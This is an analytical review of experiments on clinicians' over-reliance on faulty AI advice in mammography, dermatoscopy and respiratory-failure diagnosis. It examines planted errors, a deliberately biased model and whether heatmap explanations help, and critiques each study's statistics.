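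Even with its planted errors, the AI was right 73% of the time and the radiologists 64%, so they would have done better to copy every suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Telling them to be more sceptical would therefore have helped only if they had mainly doubted the wrong grades. Radiologists who gave a right answer despite a wrong suggestion took longer than average, 89 seconds per mammogram compared with 79, but this may only mean that careful readers are slower. Most participants were not screening specialists, and more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week. They all used their own monitors, which show less detail than those in a reading room.

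Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used this set-up to test two possible remedies, explaining the AI's grades and changing radiologists' attitudes to AI. To test explanations, they compared three groups. One saw only the suggested grades. The second could also open a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that had supposedly most influenced the AI. The third could open the heatmap and a chart of how much features such as a lump's shape and margin had supposedly contributed to the grade. To test attitudes, they gave four other groups all the explanations, but first showed one group a video about the strengths of medical AI, one a video about its weaknesses, one a video about both, and one no video. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

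This is only weak evidence that the remedies don't work. If the seven groups were about equal, each had 13 radiologists, who together saw roughly 100 wrong suggestions. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is then at least 12 points, so the team could easily have missed a useful effect. The chart had little chance to help, because radiologists looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where it was available. They opened the heatmaps in 83% of cases, but a senior radiologist had drawn these by hand, and a real model's heatmaps might look quite different.

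The team's measure of error also hides mistakes, because a grade that is too high cancels out one that is too low. This is why the average errors were so small, 0.05 of a grade for radiologists with little experience of AI tools and 0.06 for those with much. Since the planted errors were balanced in both directions, a group that accepted all of them could have the same average as a group that rejected all of them. If the team also compared the explanation groups on this average, the comparison is almost no evidence of whether explanations help radiologists catch errors.

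### Cancers that the AI does not mark

Screening software can also fail by not marking a cancer, which leaves the radiologist no visible grade to dispute. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial product from Lunit. The product marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes throughout.

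The errors in this study were the AI's own, but the team deliberately chose cases to include many of them. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and had marked something on 14 cancer-free mammograms. It was right about the other 32 cases, 26 with cancer and six without.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Alberdi and colleagues had found a similar effect with older software, but they had to compare two different groups of readers. Here the same readers had already found most of these cancers on the same images, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain the fall.

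The readers did better with the AI on the 14 cancer-free mammograms that it had marked. Their median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that may help explain this. The AI had marked it in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

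A simpler explanation for both results is that the readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, whatever the AI showed them. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the order may have contributed. But false alarms fell by only 18 points, so a general reluctance of that size would still leave part of the 32-point fall in sensitivity unexplained. Half of the readers would have to start with the AI to separate its effect from that of the order.

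The eye tracking was meant to show why readers missed the cancers. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the lower fixation rate as "reduced search effort". In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane goes further, concluding that the visual search itself contracted.

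That may be so, but the measured change is tiny. Readers spent about 25 seconds on a mammogram with no prompts, so a change of 0.03 fixations per second amounts to less than one fixation per mammogram. This alone seems unlikely to make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. A reader can miss a cancer by not looking at it, or by looking at it and judging it harmless. An unmarked image might encourage both, and the overall fixation rate does not distinguish between them. It would be more informative to know how long each reader looked at the cancers they found alone but missed with the AI.

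The team also found that the AI changed the readers' gaze only when it was wrong. This is odd, because readers could not know when it was wrong. If people search less when the AI marks nothing, they should do so whether the breast is healthy or has a cancer the AI missed. The study had only six cases in which the AI correctly marked nothing, so it probably could not have detected the effect in those cases.

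Searching less of the image is not necessarily harmful, either. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, led by Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and they became more accurate. But the same habit would be dangerous if the cancer were somewhere the AI had not flagged.

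Readers may also find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to notice a cancer the AI failed to flag. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When that opinion was wrong, they had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the AI. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its wrong opinions were probably false alarms.

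### From the grade to the biopsy

Unlike a wrong recall decision, a wrong grade affects a woman's care only if it changes what happens next. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, measured both the grade and the plan. They had 20 radiology residents read 15 invented cases, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each case had a patient history and a written description of the findings, but no images. It also had an estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation, both attributed to an AI. Residents gave a BI-RADS grade and then chose between routine screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and biopsy.

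Each case had two versions, one with a right estimate and one with a wrong estimate that differed from it by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random. The experiment compares right and wrong advice on the same cases, but it has no baseline without AI advice. Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

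| | Correct with right estimate | Correct with wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: grade | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents: plan | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: grade | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents: plan | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents but greatly worsened the early-stage residents' performance. The effect was worst on cancer cases, where early-stage residents chose the right plan 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. Even with a correct estimate, they gave only 44% of these cases the right grade. So they often chose the right plan without recognizing how suspicious the findings were, perhaps because they relied on the AI's high risk estimate.

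Dusunceli Atman and colleagues argue that wrong advice harms the plan more than the grade. Their main evidence is that, of the 93 cases with a wrong estimate that residents had graded correctly, 18 (19.4%) still got a plan that followed the estimate. The team thinks that in these cases residents kept their own judgment about the findings but gave it up when they had to act. This would be worrying, because a hospital that checked only the grades would not notice the harm.

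The figure is cause for concern, but it does not show that the plan is more vulnerable than the grade. The team reports the opposite pattern, a wrong grade with a right plan, in only 4.3% of evaluations, which does not fit its own totals. With wrong estimates, residents gave 93 right grades and 101 right plans. If 18 of the right grades went with a wrong plan, at most 75 cases had both right, so at least 26 of the right plans went with a wrong grade. That is at least 17% of the 150 evaluations, which makes this pattern more common than a right grade with a wrong plan.

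Residents also gave only one answer per case, so the experiment could not show whether anyone changed a plan. Some of the 18 might have chosen the same plan without AI, for example because they did not know which plan goes with which grade. One could check this by counting how often residents chose a wrong plan after a right grade when the AI's estimate was right.

The overall drops in accuracy also don't show whether wrong estimates affected plans more than grades. Wrong estimates lowered the accuracy of plans by 16.7 percentage points and of grades by 10.7. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but each has a margin of error of about ten points, so the two may not differ. Among early-stage residents the drops were 32 and 19 points, but these residents had fewer correct grades than correct plans to begin with. In relative terms, accuracy fell by about two-fifths for plans and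 a third for grades.

These results are also hard to compare with those of the earlier experiments because the scoring was different. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues treated grades 1 and 2 as equivalent, and likewise 4 and 5, so they counted only errors that would normally change the next step in the patient's care. Dratsch and colleagues scored whether readers gave the correct BI-RADS category, so some of the errors they counted may have made no difference to the patient. Between grades 2 and 5, though, only confusing 4 with 5 leaves the next step unchanged. Most wrong grades would therefore matter in practice, though the consequences would range from an extra appointment to a delayed cancer diagnosis.

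An AI can also influence a reader without changing the grade or the plan. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents graded mammograms first alone and then with an AI. According to a summary by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the residents changed their grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, mostly upwards. When only their confidence changed, it was usually because they trusted the AI, not because they had seen something new. A resident who becomes more confident in a wrong grade may be less likely to ask a colleague.

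The advanced residents resisted the wrong estimates surprisingly well, given how badly wrong suggestions affected far more experienced specialists in the studies by Dratsch and colleagues and Taib and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the residents read descriptions instead of images. When a description of a lump uses terms that suggest cancer, a reader who knows those terms can see that a low risk estimate must be wrong. The advanced residents did see this, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was one out of five. On a real mammogram, the radiologist has to find the lump and judge its shape before being able to tell that the AI is wrong. Good training may therefore protect readers well against advice that conflicts with a written report, but much less against advice about an image they still have to interpret.

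## Skin lesions with a classifier made to give wrong answers

Dermatologists often examine a suspicious mark through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. They usually try to name the condition, rather than grade the image as a radiologist grades a mammogram, because marks that look alike can need very different treatment. Software for this task is typically a classifier, a model that assigns a probability to each diagnosis on a fixed list. Experimenters can make its advice wrong by moving the highest probability from the right diagnosis to a wrong one.

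In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) first measured how much their unaltered classifier helped clinicians, then made it give wrong answers. Their images showed seven kinds of pigmented lesion. They classed three as malignant, which were melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group combining very early carcinomas with the sun-damaged patches that can precede them (actinic keratoses). The four benign kinds were moles, dermatofibromas (small firm nodules), blood-vessel lesions and harmless growths of the skin's outer cells. On an even mix of the seven kinds, the classifier was right about 78% of the time.

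### Four kinds of support

The team recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, mainly through the International Society of Dermoscopy. They included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners (GPs). On a website, raters diagnosed batches of 28 images, four of each type of lesion. They diagnosed each image first without support and then with one of four kinds of support.

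One kind of support showed the classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and another gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant. A third showed similar images with known diagnoses, four from each category. The fourth used no AI and showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

Showing raters seven separate probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, close to what the classifier achieved by itself. Showing them earlier raters' choices also helped, but the malignancy probability and the similar images did not. A malignancy probability doesn't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma, so it was poorly suited to the task. The similar images could have helped with that, but they took more effort. Raters spent 16.5 seconds on a lesion with them, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and used the similar images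 less as the test went on.

### Why beginners gained most

Raters with less dermatoscopy experience gained more from the seven probabilities. The correlation was weak (−0.18), so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in raters' gains.

Raters with under a year's experience changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the probabilities, while experts changed 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it was faster than the rater's own average. The least experienced raters tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident.

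Experts gained 13.4 percentage points on the diagnoses they were unsure about and nothing on those they were confident about (−0.7 points). Their confident diagnoses were usually right, so there were few mistakes for correct advice to fix. Only 15 raters had more than ten years' experience, so the exact figures for experts are uncertain.

The team concluded that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. But in the experiment, when the classifier favoured a different diagnosis from theirs, experts switched 30% of the time even when they were confident, and 54% of the time when they were not.

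### Switching the probabilities

In the second experiment, 155 raters took tests that showed the classifier's output only as the seven probabilities. Each test had seven images with unaltered output, two with altered output, and eight photographs that patients had taken of their own lesions. To alter the output, the team took images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly and swapped its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one.

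Compared with their first answers, the median rater did 9.5 points better with unaltered output and 6.3 points worse with altered output. The 6.3-point drop estimates the harm from wrong advice, *h*. The 9.5-point improvement is somewhat lower than the gain from correct advice, *g*, because the unaltered classifier also made errors of its own.

Tschandl and colleagues report that raters at every level of experience, including experts, were susceptible to the classifier's wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether experts lost less accuracy than beginners, because only 14 of these raters had more than ten years' experience, compared with 65 who had less than one, and each test contained only two altered images.

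The planted errors may also have been easier to reject than natural ones, because a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis is sometimes obviously wrong, such as a blood-vessel lesion for an ordinary brown mole.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found dermatologists much less willing to take advice. The team recruited mostly by email through the professional association of German dermatologists, and analysed the answers of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years in the field. Each participant rated 24 lesions on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"), then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. The team told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong for five of the 24 lesions.

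The published counts give the following accuracies.

| | First answer | After advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (19 lesions) | 67.3% | 70.5% | +3.1 points |
| Wrong advice (5 lesions) | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |
| All lesions | 63.9% | 64.9% | +1.0 point |

The dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%) and resisted wrong advice 85.6% of the time. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right on 79% of the lesions, 14 percentage points above their actual accuracy.

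Their caution did not make the AI safe to use, either. They gained 3.1 points when it was right and lost 7.1 when it was wrong, so they would break even with an AI that was wrong about 31% of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 21% of the time, so they gained little overall.

After seeing the advice, the dermatologists were 27 points more accurate on lesions with correct advice than on lesions with wrong advice, but the gap was already 16 points before they saw any advice. The team had randomly chosen the five lesions that received wrong advice, and those lesions happened to be harder than the rest.

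Küper and colleagues report that dermatologists followed correct advice more than wrong advice. They measured this with the "weight of advice", which is how far the dermatologist moved from their first answer toward the AI's marker, as a share of the distance between the two. The average was about a tenth for both kinds of advice, and the difference was small, though statistically significant. Correct advice also agreed more often with what the dermatologist already thought. A dermatologist who moved from 70 to 80 because the AI's marker was at 80 would count as following the advice completely without having changed their mind. The difference may therefore partly reflect agreement rather than an ability to spot errors.

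The counts of right and wrong answers show the opposite pattern. Dermatologists abandoned 14% of their right answers after wrong advice but only 10% of their wrong answers after correct advice. The scoring may explain this, because an answer between 41 and 60 always counted as wrong. For a malignant lesion, a dermatologist who moved from 70 to 58 had abandoned a right answer, while one who began at 30 had to pass 60 to count as adopting the AI's answer. Either way, the dermatologists mostly disregarded both good and bad advice, and there is little evidence here that they could tell the two apart.

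### Who relied on the AI

Küper's team mainly wanted to find out which psychological traits predict reliance on AI advice. Dermatologists who generally trusted technology reported more trust in this AI. Those who trusted it more adopted more of the correct advice and resisted less of the wrong advice. The effect was modest. The paper states that trust explained 24% of the variation in adoption and 21% in resistance, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger numbers appear to be correlations that the team forgot to square.

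Dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the AI less, adopted less of its correct advice and resisted more of its wrong advice. The effect of experience through trust was small, roughly one percentage point per ten years of practice. Enthusiasm for technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of hard thinking predicted neither trust nor reliance.

Tschandl's earlier experiment found that experts could be misled, but it didn't find that they were as easy to mislead as beginners. The greater resistance of experienced doctors in Küper's study therefore doesn't really contradict Tschandl's results, although Küper and colleagues say it does. In Küper's sample, years in practice had no significant relationship with accuracy, either before or after the advice.

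### Where the two experiments differ

Wrong advice lowered skin specialists' accuracy by similar amounts in both experiments, a median of 6.3 points in Tschandl's and a mean of 7.1 in Küper's. But the overall gain from using the AI was 13.3 points in Tschandl's experiment and 1.0 in Küper's, even though unaided accuracy (63.6% and 63.9%) and the quality of the AI (about 78% and 79%) were almost identical.

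Answering before seeing the advice can't explain this, because participants in both experiments did so. It also doesn't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) had 50 British GPs diagnose ten skin lesions, first alone and then with a fictitious AI that was wrong about two of them. On those two, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%, so the GPs must have abandoned at least half of their right answers, even though they knew the test was a simulation.

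The GPs' results do support an explanation based on expertise. Most of them had under five years' experience, and 70% had not used a dermatoscope in the past year. Those who used one regularly were better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, although Micocci and colleagues based this on only five GPs classed as resilient. But the GPs also gained far more from correct advice than Küper's dermatologists did, about 14 points on average. The AI could therefore be wrong about 38% of the time before it did the GPs net harm, a slightly higher error rate than for the dermatologists.

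Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed Küper's data together with an earlier experiment in which 244 members of the public assigned paintings to art periods. That experiment also had 24 items and five planted errors. Before the wrong advice, the public were right 51% of the time, the same as the dermatologists, but their accuracy then fell by 17.2 points. Their adoption of correct advice was 31% and their resistance to wrong advice was 67%. Because both groups started from the same accuracy, the public's larger loss can't have come from having more right answers to abandon. The dermatologists' expertise is a likely reason for the difference, though people may also be more careful about skin cancer than about paintings.

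Expertise explains less of the difference between Küper's participants and Tschandl's, because more than half of Tschandl's first group were also board-certified dermatologists. Even the experts in that group changed 14.7% of their diagnoses. In Küper's experiment, advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in only 4.3% of cases. These figures are not fully comparable, because Tschandl's raters had seven options and could also switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. But Küper's early-career dermatologists gained no more from the AI than their seniors, which would be surprising if long experience made people ignore it.

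Other dermatologists have also taken advice readily, so low reliance is not a general trait of dermatologists. In a smaller part of Tschandl's work, eight dermatologists and three residents reconsidered patients they had treated months before, without being reminded of it. With the classifier's probabilities, they gave the correct diagnosis in 75.0% of cases, up from 55.6% when they had seen the patients in person, though some of that gain may have come from considering the cases a second time. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Diversity of Dermatological Skin Color Pathology* cites another experiment, in which 12 board-certified dermatologists improved from 65.0% to 73.6% with a classifier. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, where an LLM gave answers with citations, dermatology physicians adopted 64% of the correct advice that contradicted them.

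### The display and the kind of error

How the AI presented its advice seems a more promising explanation. Küper's marker was always between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, so the advice never showed more than 85% confidence. In Tschandl's experiment, raters switched more often when the classifier gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They tended to keep their diagnosis only if the classifier ranked it second or third. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), whose slider design Küper followed, also found that the advice's confidence and the person's own both affected whether people used the advice.

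Tschandl's display also gave raters more information they could check. If the AI suggests a dermatofibroma, a dermatologist can look at the lesion again for signs of one, but an 80% probability of malignancy gives them nothing specific to look for. The single malignancy probability in Tschandl's first experiment resembled Küper's marker, and it didn't help raters either. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the display, because those raters chose among seven diagnoses and Küper's dermatologists between only two. A slider also doesn't stop everyone from taking advice, as the public's judgments of paintings show. To separate the effect of the display from that of the participants, researchers would have to show the same dermatologists both displays.

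The way the teams made their errors is a weaker explanation. Tschandl swapped in random diagnoses, whereas Küper moved the marker to the wrong side of the scale. This can't directly explain why people used correct advice differently, though obvious mistakes might have put some of Küper's dermatologists off the AI altogether. But it does affect how well either loss predicts what would happen with a commercial tool, whose mistakes may be mostly in one direction.

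*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialists saw after an AI assessment. The AI had diagnosed only 28.6% of them correctly, partly because its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible. It might label a lesion a melanoma even if a harmless mole was far more likely. Dermatologists who used this tool would see many false alarms and much less false reassurance.

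Clinicians may respond differently when an AI calls a lesion malignant than when it calls one benign. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a seemingly benign lesion if an AI called it malignant. If the AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% said this would not make them less likely to biopsy it. If they behave as they say, errors in a cautious tool would lead mostly to unnecessary biopsies. But the GPs in Micocci's study followed the AI in both cases, and their accuracy fell significantly on both the benign lesion it called malignant and the malignant one it called benign.

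### Would explanations have helped?

Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations could reduce the harm from a faulty classifier. Küper and colleagues, whose AI gave no explanations, suggest that they might persuade experienced doctors to take its advice more seriously. Later experiments with melanoma had mixed results on whether explanations improve accuracy at all. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), AI support made 116 clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations improved accuracy compared with predictions alone, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse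 and 22 staying the same. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they could rise even if explanations made the AI's errors more convincing.

Tschandl's team also found a use for explanations that does not require trusting the AI. Heatmaps showed that the classifier gave unusual weight to the skin around a lesion when it diagnosed actinic keratosis. The team realized that sun damage in the surrounding skin was a clue that people often miss, and taught 189 medical students to look for it, which they could do without the classifier. The students then diagnosed 47.3% of these lesions correctly, up from 32.5%. They retook the same test straight after the hint, and some may have just begun to choose actinic keratosis more often, but their accuracy across all seven categories also rose, from 55.2% to 59.1%.

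## Hospital patients with respiratory failure and a biased model

Tschandl's team learned from the classifier's heatmaps by comparing them across many lesions. A hospital clinician sees only the heatmaps for the patient at hand and has to judge from them whether to believe the model. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the same university tested this safeguard in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which the medical journal JAMA published in December 2023. They showed clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model and gave half of the clinicians heatmaps that exposed the bias.

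The patients all had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply the body with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. It has three common causes. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, heart failure lets fluid back up into them, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting narrowing of the airways, usually from smoking. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. Doctors give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics to drain the fluid in heart failure, and steroids for COPD, so a wrong diagnosis usually leads to the wrong drug.

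### Nine patients

The team recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients without a medical degree. The participants' median age was 34, and all of them cared for patients with respiratory failure at work. In an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023, they read up to nine vignettes, each with a patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

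According to The Hospitalist, participants first saw two patients without AI, as a baseline, then six with AI predictions, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six AI patients and from a biased model for the other three, and participants did not know which model was which. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

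For each patient, participants separately judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were to have contributed to the respiratory failure. A judgment counted as correct if it agreed with the reference diagnosis, and accuracy was the share of correct judgments. A clinician who recognized a patient's pneumonia and ruled out COPD, but wrongly added heart failure, got two of the three judgments right.

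### Building a bias into the model

The model gave each of the three diagnoses a score from 0 to 100. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's public registration, describes how the team biased these scores. One version gave a high score for pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high score for heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high score for COPD whenever the X-ray had a particular image filter on it. Each participant saw only one biased version, and its scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

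Models can learn such rules without anyone intending it. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, describes them as shortcuts, meaning chance or misleading correlations in the training data. For example, if doctors have often overlooked heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may associate being female with a low risk of heart failure.

A systematic error falls on the same kind of patient every time, so it concentrates harm that random errors would spread across patients, even if the total number of mistakes is the same. It can also go unnoticed in a model's average accuracy, particularly if the affected group is small. An editorial led by Rohan Khera of Yale, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, argues that automation bias, or deferring to a model, may benefit the patients for whom the model works well and harm those for whom it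 does not.

Systematic errors should be easier to catch in one respect, because they follow a pattern. A clinician who had seen twenty patients over 80 might notice that the model predicted pneumonia in all of them. Jabbour's participants saw the biased model only three times, so they had little chance to spot the pattern. The heatmaps were meant to show the fault in a single patient instead.

### What happened to accuracy

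Participants were right in 73.0% of their judgments without AI. The table gives their accuracy with AI and the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The biased model lowered participants' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. The loss was well beyond chance, with a confidence interval of 7.2 to 15.5 points. Most of it was in specificity, here the share of absent diseases that participants correctly ruled out, as expected given that every version of the bias made the model report a disease too often. In practice, these commission errors could lead to antibiotics for patients without an infection, or diuretics for patients without excess fluid.

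The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, about a fifth, but this could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful partial benefit is still possible, but a full recovery is very unlikely.

The evidence that heatmaps made the standard model more helpful is thin, although several news accounts reported that they did. The difference was only 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals for the gains without and with heatmaps (0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9) overlap for about two-thirds of their length. Comparing the two models is more informative. If participants had used the heatmaps to tell good predictions from bad ones, heatmaps should have helped much more with the biased model, but they added 2.3 points with that model and 1.5 with the standard one.

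The 11.3-point loss may understate how much the biased score affected the diagnosis it concerned. The registered definition of accuracy counts all three judgments for each patient, but the bias directly altered only one of the three scores. If the published figures follow that definition, and participants judged the other two diagnoses as well as they did unaided, accuracy on the biased diagnosis fell by about 34 points. That estimate may be too high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on withheld predictions, in which inaccurate predictions lowered the accuracy of the corresponding treatment choices from 62% to 50%.

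The 2023 trial also measured treatment choice as a secondary outcome. Participants could select any combination of antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, or none. The team registered the trial in October 2023, nine months after collecting the last data, so the registration can't show that they chose their outcomes before seeing the results. This hardly matters for the main finding, which is large and follows directly from the design, but it would be a reason for caution about differences between smaller groups of participants.

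### How much bias clinicians could afford

With a gain *g* of 2.9 points from the standard model and a loss *h* of 11.3 from the biased one, the break-even share is

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%.

Clinicians would on average do better with the model than without it if it were biased for fewer than about one patient in five. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or 33%. This apparently large improvement depends on the two differences between the groups that chance could explain.

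This 20% is the share of patients for whom the model is biased, not the share of predictions that are wrong. Each participant saw 18 predictions, three for each of six patients, and three of the 18 came from the biased rule. At the break-even point, biased predictions would make up about 7% of all predictions. Some of these would be right, because some patients over 80 do have pneumonia, and the standard model would also make some errors of its own. The threshold therefore can't be compared with the 31% for Küper's dermatologists, which was a share of wrong suggestions.

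The experiment is still relevant to fairness. Suppose a hospital uses the model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and 200 of its 1,000 patients with respiratory failure are in that age group. If we take the experiment's figures at face value, accuracy rises by 2.9 points for the 800 younger patients and falls by 11.3 points for the 200 older ones, so the average barely changes. An audit of overall accuracy would miss that the older patients were receiving much worse diagnoses than before the hospital started using the model.

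The threshold is also very imprecise. Varying only the gain from the standard model across its confidence interval would put the threshold between about 4% and 32%. Participants also always made their unaided assessments first, so *g* and *h* both depend on how accurate they would have been without AI later in the survey. If fatigue would have lowered their unaided accuracy to 71%, the standard model really added 4.9 points and the biased one took away 9.3, so the threshold rises to 35%. If practice would have raised it to 75%, the gain is only 0.9 points and the loss is 13.3, so the threshold drops to 6%. The gap between the two models is 14.2 points in either case, so it is a more reliable result than the threshold.

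### Bones and body fat

The team used a common technique called Grad-CAM to make the heatmaps from the chest X-rays. Participants in the heatmap group saw one for each diagnosis that scored above 50.

The standard model's heatmap could highlight the area a doctor would want it to. In an example from the University of Michigan, it covers part of the lung of a patient with pneumonia. In another example, the heatmap from the version biased by age instead highlights the collarbones, the other bones of the chest and the spine. That patient did not have pneumonia, but some participants diagnosed it anyway. The team had trained this version to predict age, using features such as bone density, which tends to decline with age, and then presented it to participants as a predictor of pneumonia. Michael Sjoding, another of the senior researchers, told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health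 care* (2023) that the heatmap for the version biased by weight highlighted body fat.

These heatmaps correctly showed that the model was using parts of the image unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the fault obvious and had expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the predictions.

This was close to the best case for catching errors with heatmaps. Many natural errors would not show up this way, because a model can rely on the right part of the lung and still reach the wrong conclusion. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) write in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that these maps can indicate where a model is "looking" but not what it "sees". A heatmap on an X-ray also can't reveal a bias that comes from other data, such as the patient's recorded sex.

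The experiment also did not test what happens when a biased model scores below 50, the threshold for showing a heatmap. All three planted biases produced high scores, and therefore heatmaps. A model that overlooked heart failure in women, the kind of bias Wiens describes, would give those patients low scores. Under the same display rule, clinicians would get no heatmap for the missed diagnosis, so this kind of explanation would not help them avoid omission errors.

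### Why the heatmaps did not help

To benefit from the heatmap that highlighted bones, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay outside the lungs and realize that the score could not be based on signs of pneumonia. They then had to disregard the score and return to the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray. Even then, they would have learned only that the score was worthless, not whether the patient had pneumonia. At best, a heatmap could bring them back to their unaided accuracy of 73%. A clinician who took all these steps might still have been swayed by a high score.

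Jabbour and colleagues suggest that many participants didn't know enough about AI to recognize highlighted bones as a sign of bias. Two-thirds were unaware that a model could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographic characteristics. Someone who doesn't know this may take the highlighted bones for a technical quirk, or suppose that the model has detected something too subtle for a human to see.

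If that is the reason, the heatmaps should have worked better for the third who did know. The average result is compatible with this. If all the benefit went to that third, the average gain of 2.3 points would mean a gain of about 7 points among them. At the upper end of the confidence interval, their gain would be over 20 points, more than enough to cancel the average loss. But the overall figures are also compatible with no benefit for anyone, and clinicians who know that AI can be biased may still not recognize a biased prediction.

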